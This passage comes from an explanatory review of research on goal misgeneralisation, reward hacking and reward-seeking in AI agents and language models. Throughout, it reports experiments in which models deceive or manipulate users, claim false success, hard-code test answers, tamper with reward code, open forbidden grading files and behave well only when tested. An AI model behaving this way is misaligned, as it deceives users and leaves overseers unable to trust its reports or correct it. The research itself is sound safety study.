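The agent never stops learning, and nobody resets its world. Shah and colleagues ran it in 256 copies of the grid at once and tracked its "affinity" for trees, a measure on which 0 means felling no more than a random policy and 1 means felling as many as a policy that always goes for trees. They describe four stages:

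1. At first the agent moves at random and rarely fells anything, so most grids hold about 10 trees.
2. It learns to fell trees, and its reward rises to a peak. Its affinity is well above zero even when only one to three trees remain, so it clears most of the grids. A long period of almost no reward follows.
3. Its affinity falls to nearly zero when one to three trees remain. The trees return, and so does the reward.
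4. It leaves trees alone when there are six or fewer and fells them readily when there are seven or more. Most grids then hold six to nine trees.

They show one run in detail and report the same pattern with other random seeds.

Up to the peak, the agent was so poor at felling that getting faster always increased its reward. Its experience was therefore consistent with a range of goals, from felling sustainably to felling as fast as possible. These goals would lead to different behaviour only when trees were scarce, and trees became scarce only once the agent was good enough at felling to deplete them. In the report's terms, this is auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). The agent cleared the grid because it had learned its habits while trees were plentiful, even though it had no incentive to do so and gained nothing from the shift.

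One could also describe the agent as ignorant, since it had no experience of how slowly a bare grid recovers. For the failure to count as goal misgeneralisation, the agent must have been capable of pursuing the intended goal, which for Shah and colleagues means that a little further training would get it to do so. The evidence for this is indirect. The agent did learn to fell trees sustainably, but only after a long time, perhaps because it could learn so little from a bare grid.

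The agent's recovery depended on trees regrowing. At a one-in-a-million chance per step, a tree takes a million steps on average to appear on a bare grid, but if all 256 copies were bare, one would appear in some copy about every 3,900 steps. The agent could then learn from what happened after it felled or spared that tree. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the agent still drove the trees extinct and never recovered. Every action on a permanently bare grid earns nothing, so continual learning cannot favour one policy over another and cannot correct the bad goal.

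### Would the training reward have marked it down?

Langosco and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, which scores well on the training reward, from goal misgeneralisation, which scores badly. The robot that flipped the red Lego block gamed its specification, because it would have received full reward. The agent that ran past the coin received no reward, so its goal misgeneralised. A low score alone is not enough to show goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that breaks down also scores badly.

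Sometimes nobody knows what score a behaviour would have received. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from harmless questions alone. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the fault would lie in the ratings.

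How well the tree agent scores depends on the period over which reward is counted. Felling the last tree earns a point, just as felling the first one did, so the immediate reward includes no penalty for clearing the grid. The total over thousands of steps is low, however, because a bare grid yields almost nothing. Shah and colleagues intended the agent to maximise reward over the long run, so this is goal misgeneralisation. If the objective had counted only the current step, the same behaviour would have been specification gaming.

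The invented recommender that loses 800 of its 900 hard-to-predict users is harder to classify. Its predictions for each type of user stay the same, but its score can go up, go down or stay where it was:

| How the recommender is scored | Before | After | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct among current users | 75% | 87% | Specification gaming |
| Number of correct predictions | 1,350 | 870 | Goal misgeneralisation, if the policy competently pursues another goal |
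| Percentage correct among the original users | 75% | 75% | No answer |

The first and third rows score the new model with the same formula, but the first uses the audience the model has produced and the third uses the audience it inherited. The test of asking what "the training reward" would have been doesn't specify which audience to use. It gives an unambiguous answer for CoinRun because the agent had no influence over where the coin was.

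An agent that fakes its sensor reading, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, raises a similar problem. The number it receives goes up, which suggests specification gaming, and Krakovna and colleagues treat reward tampering that way. But if the agent never had a chance to fake anything in training, every reward it received there was correct, and it learned to raise the number when it should have learned to fetch diamonds. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accordingly says that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. It adds that an imperfect specification and a bad generalisation can occur together. The classification depends on whether "the reward" means the number the agent receives or the rule the designers wanted that number to follow.

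A developer may find it more useful to ask whether further training in the new situation, with the same scoring process, would correct the behaviour. Such training would correct the tree agent, provided that trees regrow. It would reinforce the use of fake diamonds, and it would not bring back the users the recommender has lost if the score is a percentage of those who remain.

Some critics reject the division between outer and inner alignment on which these labels rest. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, an essay by Alex Turner, describes a strategy of writing an objective that captures what people want, then training an AI on it so that the AI cares only about that objective. Turner considers such an objective extremely hard to write and also unnecessary. As in his argument about reward, he treats a loss function as a tool for shaping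 a network, which need not describe what anyone wants. If he is right, it is not always a fault when the reward differs from the designers' wishes or from the agent's goal. The test would still show whether a given reward discourages a given behaviour, but not which of these mismatches needs repair.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that existing definitions of goal misgeneralisation do not formally specify what counts as low reward. It proposes comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By this standard the tree agent did no harm, because without an agent nobody fells any trees and the total reward is zero, but it earned far less than it could have. If the designers also valued a standing forest, which the reward ignores, the agent could count as harmful.

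### Rare telling cases and minimax regret

The success of randomly placing the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels suggests that training needs some cases where the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such cases are rare.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward over the training levels, but in practice it finds a policy whose average is only within some tolerance ε of the best. Let α be the share of telling cases in training, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the substitute goal loses at most 1 in each telling case and nothing in the other levels, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce this policy. For example, if 1% of training levels are telling cases and ε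 is 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If 95% of levels after release are telling cases, and the policy can lose more than 0.8 in each, it can lose more than 0.76 on average.

Their alternative is minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most any policy could earn there. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains to minimise this maximum regret. An agent that ignores the coin would keep encountering levels where the coin has moved.

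The proof relies on the policy being able to observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. A policy whose regret is at most ε in every level also has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it encounters after release. By contrast, the theorem about average reward shows only that a bad policy can pass, not that training will find one.

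The guarantee has demanding assumptions. Developers must be able to train the agent on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the substitute once the adversary finds them, and the reward on those levels must be correct, though developers need not know the substitute goal in advance. Every level the agent meets after release must be one the adversary could have chosen. The guarantee also assumes a perfect adversary, although it weakens only in proportion to the adversary's errors. If the agent cannot see everything about its level, the bound changes to allow for regret that no policy could avoid.

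Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and training levels usually have more chests than keys, so collecting every key usually works well. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from these usual patterns from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

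Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked below that. The strongest combination used exact calculations of the best possible score with ACCEL, an adversary that makes new levels by editing old ones. It was robust in every maze whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero.

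Those exact calculations are not available for most real tasks, so a practical method has to estimate the best possible score, for instance from the highest score the agent has achieved in that level. In the chest maze, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. High scores are hard to reach by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the adversary overlooked important levels. When training contained no levels that could show which goal the agent had learned, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

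The theorem treats the share of telling cases as fixed, and the experimenters set it by hand. An agent able to make telling cases rarer would worsen the problem, though this is an inference that the experiments did not test. Suppose the tolerance is an average loss of 0.02 and telling cases make up 5% of experience. A policy that fails completely in all of them loses 0.05 on average, which exceeds the tolerance. If its own behaviour reduces their share to 1%, it loses only 0.01 and passes, even though it still fails in every telling case.

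The invented recommender shows how this could happen without any planning. "Predict every user" and "predict type A users" differ only for type B users, who make up half the audience at first and a tenth after 800 of them leave. As they leave, fewer cases remain that distinguish the two goals. The opposite happened in Tree Gridworld, where the agent's habit made scarcity common and so exposed the fault. Minimax regret would help only if the adversary could still find or create the missing cases, which is possible when a program can generate more mazes but not when a news site needs former readers to return.

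### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026) show in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's training history also affects which goal it learns. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. This produced 108 agents, and another 190 trained with an irrelevant object also in the maze.

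Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colours and shapes that no agent had trained to reach, and ran 100 episodes per pair. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a single score for each object. These scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

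Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Early goals also persisted, so an agent trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left only a weak preference for the new feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could then change the result considerably.

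To explain these patterns, Brown and Young model each agent with 10 hidden variables, which training adjusts until the current goal is valuable enough. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Both values start at 0, and training raises them equally until the goal is worth 2.

- Training on a red diamond makes red worth 1 and diamond worth 1. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to each feature. Red ends at 1.5 and cross at 0.5.
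- In the reverse order, cross ends at 1 and diamond at 0.5.
- If the first goal is a blue diamond and the second a red cross, all four features end at 1, because nothing in the second stage lowers the first two.

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. With 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents, it predicted the direction of 87.71% of clear preferences. This fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. With those episodes included, a version that used only the last stage of training predicted 77.28%, and one that used both goals but not their order predicted 87.10%. The order of the goals therefore mattered much less overall than which goals an agent had trained on.

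These results are for one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages, with a single random seed per agent. The persistence of early goals is also less surprising because the stages with no second object contained nothing blue, so a tendency to go towards blue things did not reduce the agent's reward. The tree agent gave up its early habit, but only after the habit had caused it to lose nearly all its reward.

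## Experiments with language models that influence their own feedback

A language model produces text in response to an input called the prompt. It has already learned a good deal about people, software and tests, so it has more ways to raise a score than the small networks that learned to run past coins or fell trees. Its answers can affect its own feedback through two loops. In the first, developers train the model on reactions to its answers, so an answer that sways the person reacting also changes the model. In the second, the model stays fixed but its answers become part of its later input, for instance when it revises an essay over several rounds, so its behaviour can shift within one session.

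In most of these experiments, the researchers created the loophole themselves. The rates they report depend on how easy the loophole was to find, whether the prompt mentioned it, and whether the users were simulated.

### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the first loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model on these ratings and collected new conversations with the updated version, much as a company might retrain a chatbot on its customers' reactions.

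| Setting | What the simulated users approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to keep | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Not hearing about an error in a booking tool they could not see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | The conversation in general, after taking a risk that turned out pleasantly | To leave out the drawbacks of the risk |
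| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the model behaved well almost everywhere, although it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave poor advice about risks. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings, then became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned to behave harmfully. The researchers created the opportunity for this behaviour by deciding what the users would approve of, but the model came upon it only through random variation in its answers.

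Most of this behaviour exploited users without changing them. Each therapy-talk conversation consisted of one answer and one rating, and the user already wanted to keep the habit. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a person's values. The action-advice setting comes closest to auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), because the model's answer changed what the user did next, which changed the later ratings. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, since users who took the harmful step had a good experience.

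In the therapy-talk setting, they then made only some users susceptible. Even when these were 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, encouraging everyone gets 2, and giving each group what it approves of gets 100. The model could identify the susceptible users from background text that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on that particular cue.

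Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Filtering often helped, but none of the several versions they tried was best in every setting. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned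 harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out private reasoning before it answered, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They had not trained the model on such reasoning, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answers, so it does not establish whether the model was trying to win approval. The experiment shows that a model can learn manipulation without planning far ahead, because conversations lasted only one or two turns. Exploratory runs with up to 10 turns were unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

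These results date from 2024 and come from invented users and models that are small by today's standards. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes related experiments where people judged answers to questions and programming problems. Models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade these evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also trained models on a reward that depended only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests, which had fewer side effects. On the questions, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. This comparison changes the reward but keeps the human evaluators, which links the persuasion to the flaw in the reward.

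### Answers that return as input

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied the second loop with college application essays. One language model played both author and judge. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it. This cycle ran five times. Three human annotators separately scored each version using the same marking guide.

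With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, which were the standard of comparison. The human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores for later essays improved. The flaw was in the judge's own scoring, and nobody had planted a loophole or told the model about one.

The researchers suggest that author and judge share the same blind spots because they are the same model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5's scores stayed close to the human ones when it scored the essays one at a time, without seeing the earlier rounds. The conversation history therefore seems to matter. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three instead of one. The gap was not statistically significant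 when one saw more rounds than the other.

In another 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise tweets to increase engagement. According to Jane Pan and colleagues' summary, engagement and toxicity both increased, as measured with simulated people. This loop met its target but increased toxicity, which the target left out, whereas the essay loop failed to meet its target.

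Programmers now use similar loops to have AI agents write software. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could repeatedly run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the written specification also required. Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. Further revision did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

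In one run, an agent had to write a compiler. Its first version was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version looked up the expected outputs in a stored table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it kept the lookup table. This procedure was a small outer loop within a single coding job, of the same kind that trained simulated learners to steer their data.

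Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, which is too broad. They found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together, and weaker models had larger gaps. Both findings suggest a lack of skill. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap for a database program from 35 percentage points to 9 but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

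Feedback can also be wrong, not just incomplete. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results for code they were revising and found that even recent models often changed their code to fit those results. The models could not alter the tests. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behaviour, but a considerable amount remained.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When several agents share their work, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 agents in total (each session that submitted work counts as one agent). Each agent received a programming problem in which the researcher had planted one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. In most conditions, agents were not told about the faulty test. The instructions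 forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The experiments involved no real or simulated users.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' submissions was still empty and they had no one to imitate. The increase came from telling agents how their work would be scored, not from putting them in a team. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. When team agents saw an empty record but not the sentence, only 4 of 68 (6%) did.

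Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison exaggerates the effect if cheating is more likely on some problems than others, because both the first cheat and the later ones would tend to occur on those problems. A more controlled experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

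These results mainly concern imitation, since the cheat came from another agent. To compare this with how agents react to their own work, Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's submission or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was described as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was described as their own. Vaid had planted the supposed earlier attempt, so no agent was responding to its own work.

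Another experiment came closer to testing a loop in which an agent's own output affects its later behaviour. Agents solved one problem with a record showing a teammate's accepted cheat, then a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The conversation still contained both the agents' own earlier cheating and the teammate's, so the result cannot separate the two influences. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen the teammate's cheat, compared with 32% if it had not.

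An accepted cheat might spread because agents take the acceptance as permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. The evidence supports both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that approval matters. But in an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, the rejected code still showed how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated.

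Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after the same three rounds. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

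The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The models may therefore rank differently in other experiments.

### Tampering with the measurement

In the tomato-watering gridworld, an agent can interfere with the scoring process by making dry tomatoes look watered, whereas copying a test's wrong answer leaves that process unchanged. In Çağatan and Zhao's text version, GPT-5-mini's observed reward was well above its real performance but only about a quarter of the maximum of roughly 55. GPT-4.1-mini had a similar gap, with 10.72 observed and 3.64 real. An agent that knew how to fake the measurement and was trying to should have scored much closer to 55. These scores could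 equally come from models that sometimes made dry tomatoes look watered without intending to.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, though on other gridworlds. In one, a boat is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Without training, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one arrow. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but it earned 9.43 points, fewer than the 24.07 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps.

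The trained models provide clearer evidence. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 points by moving back and forth, while their hidden performance score was near zero. They had shown no such gap between the two scores before training. The researchers tried prompts to explore, a longer memory of past moves and more detailed credit for individual steps in other worlds, but these did not fix similar failures there. The loophole was built into the game, and the prompts did not mention it.

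Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, asked whether minor gaming could lead to tampering with the reward itself. Their five tasks became steadily more serious:

1. Agreeing with a user's political opinions.
2. Overrating weak poems that a user plans to submit with a graduate school application.
3. Claiming that an unfinished checklist is complete, despite a note that the user will check.
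4. Doing the same without the note.
5. Editing a mock copy of the code that computes the model's reward, along with a test that guards it.

Researchers trained models on the earlier tasks in a series and tested them on the last. Some models edited the reward code, but Williams and colleagues point out that this happened very rarely and only after a carefully designed series of training tasks.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave nearly the same tasks to models with fixed weights, replacing the political questions with philosophical ones. After each attempt, a model saw its reward and, if the reward was low, had to reflect on how to improve before trying again. On the fourth task, GPT-4o-mini never gamed the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so at least once in 2% of the sessions with reflection, which could each include several attempts.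 For one of the other models, the share of such sessions with gaming reached 97%.

The set-up pushed the models strongly towards gaming. The prompt said that they were being trained by reinforcement learning, and that neither the user nor the model scoring them could see the commands they ran. It was too late to finish the checklist, so an honest report always received a low reward, and only gaming could get a higher one. There were no real users. The experiment shows that reflection can lead a model to a strategy it would almost never try at first, but not how often that would happen if honest work could also get a high reward.

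Reflection alone never led a model to edit its reward code. McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on its successful attempts from the first four tasks. The model occasionally tampered with the reward in two of the three runs that trained it on attempts found through reflection. It never did so when trained on ordinary single attempts, but two of those three runs ended early because they had produced too few successes to continue, which left much less opportunity for tampering to emerge.

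*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether models could learn to exploit flaws they had not been told to use. It describes four "vulnerability games" with planted flaws. These let a model gain reward by behaving safely only in situations that look like tests, by copying text to improve an automatic metric, by overstating how likely its answers are to be correct, or by changing a score field it could edit. Models often learned to exploit these flaws, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. The habits transferred to other tasks only to a limited extent, but a second model could acquire them by training on the first one's output. In several cases, they were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them.

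These games extend the 2024 result from user approval to automatic scoring. In both, reinforcement learning found loopholes the prompt did not point out. Neither result shows how often such loopholes occur when companies train models.

### What warnings change

Warnings can greatly affect how often models use a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests to each of 89 computing tasks. A monitor recorded every time an agent opened those files, so nobody had to judge its intentions. The agents received either no warning or one of four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the percentage of runs in which they opened the files.

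| Model | No warning | General warning | Warning of a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the five models, even a general warning roughly halved the rate, and more specific warnings almost eliminated the behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after a general warning than without one. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the solution and test scripts instead and then reasoned that the instruction covered only reading.

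The first column probably overstates how often models knowingly broke a rule. Without a warning, the only guidance was a note in the folder that described its contents but did not forbid using them. Claude Opus 5 once told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. But the monitor could detect only the planted shortcuts, so agents may have used others.

The choice of test matters as much as the wording. Roth and colleagues also tested all of these models except Gemini on two other benchmarks. The models cheated in at most 2% of tasks on one, and in 78% to 100% on the other, which was the source of Vaid's faulty problems. Vaid's agents cheated in only 7% of cases when working alone, although they used a different model. Vaid also ended every prompt with an explicit rule against cheating, which may account for part of the difference. A model's rate of reward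 hacking is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the instructions.

### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved on tests unrelated to programming. They first taught a model about certain cheats, either through its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those cheats worked.

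Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They added three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. In one version, the prompt described these cheats and asked the model not to use them, yet all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. In the other version, the models' only source of information about the cheats was a set of about 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

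Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged its rate over six tests. In the version with documents, the average for models that had learned to cheat ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The highest average came from an Olmo model that framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test, which accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 percentage points. The same model scored at most 5.5% on any other test.

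The reproduction also included models that received the same training with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its counterpart without cheats. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, whose counterpart had also become somewhat worse. Two of the four models already misbehaved more after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this. Some of the wider misbehaviour may therefore come from how researchers teach a model about cheating, rather than from the reward it earns by cheating.

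OpenAI had obtained a more reassuring result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Versions of its o3-mini and GPT-4o models that had learned to reward hack scored 0% for misbehaviour on the main test, though the GPT-4o version showed more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona.

Getting a model to cheat can be difficult. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used do not readily generalise cheating from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily. In the British reproduction, however, GPT-OSS models failed to learn cheating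 from documents alone. How readily a model discovers a cheat may therefore be separate from how readily it reuses one it has been shown.

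## Measurements of whether trained models pursue the score itself

A model that hard-codes the answers to a test may have learned a trick that happened to be rewarded, or it may work out what its grader rewards and do that. Both kinds get the same score, but they would behave differently if the grader changed or were removed. Researchers have long argued about whether training tends to produce the second kind, and they have recently begun to measure whether it does.

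### The dispute over what reward does

Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens an agent's habits without becoming the agent's goal. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and grabbing trash. The robot may later learn that the button causes the strengthening, but Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training never gave it a desire for button presses. A robot that cares about trash even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

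Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward as for wanting reward itself. This answers the common argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents with high reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that want reward, the goal or red objects will all do equally well.

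Turner's claim is narrower than the title suggests. He defines a "reward optimiser" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He expects capable agents to value reward somewhat, but not as their main goal. He notes that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how most of the systems people now worry about are trained. These models are pretrained on text about rewards, graders and test suites, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward that an untrained robot would lack. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

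*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts both sides of the dispute into one framework. It treats a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence the model's actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Turner's trash-grabbing routine is one such pattern, and a desire for reward is another. The paper's rule is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for".

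They apply this to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that wants to pass the correct tests gets a high reward, but one that also wants to pass the faulty tests and please the reward model gets a higher one. An agent might instead want a high number in the log file, and training will reinforce that desire too if passing tests is the best way to raise the number. If the agent can edit the log without changing the reward used in training, editing it won't reinforce that desire.

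Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could lead a model to get the maximum reward. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected by training. A schemer wants something else in the long run and seeks selection as a means to it. A "kludge" is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour. Because all three can get the same reward, selection doesn't favour one over another, and the outcome depends on other tendencies of training. For example, a single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler to learn, but narrow motives need less reasoning. If the reward is flawed, a model with the motives its developers intended gets less reward than any of the three, although training may still leave those motives in place if it stops short of the maximum.

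The framework therefore supports Turner's point that selection alone does not produce a desire for reward, but also explains how such a desire could spread once it exists. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the framework leaves out a model's reflection on its own goals, which might be the main influence on those goals.

### Kinds of reward-seeking

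A model that pursues its score could have any of several goals. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, distinguishes the first three below from the fourth, scheming.

| Motive | What the model wants | What it might sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | A high reward for the current attempt at a task | Its chances of being deployed later |
| Return on the action | Strong reinforcement of the action it is now taking | The reward for the attempt as a whole |
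| Influence in deployment | To shape what the model does after release | Reward now, if taking it would arouse suspicion |
| Reward as a means | Some further goal that requires surviving training | Reward, whenever it stops serving that goal |

Reward on the episode and return on the action differ because reinforcement learning usually strengthens an action according to the rewards that follow it. The return at step t is

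Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent can earn either 3 points now or 4 points at the next step. An agent that wants the largest total for the episode waits for the 4 points. An agent that wants the largest return on its current action takes the 3, because the 4 points count as only 2. If training gives one undiscounted reward at the end of an attempt, as is common for language models, the two motives lead to the same behaviour.

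These differences affect how easily developers could notice a problem. In an "honest test", developers give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated system. A model that cares only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if that means it won't be deployed, while a model that wants influence after release should decline to do so. The test works only if the model believes the offer. Training against failures may teach the model to distrust such offers, or may select for a model that hides its motives.

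Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to cover any of these motives, and their method is not designed to tell them apart.

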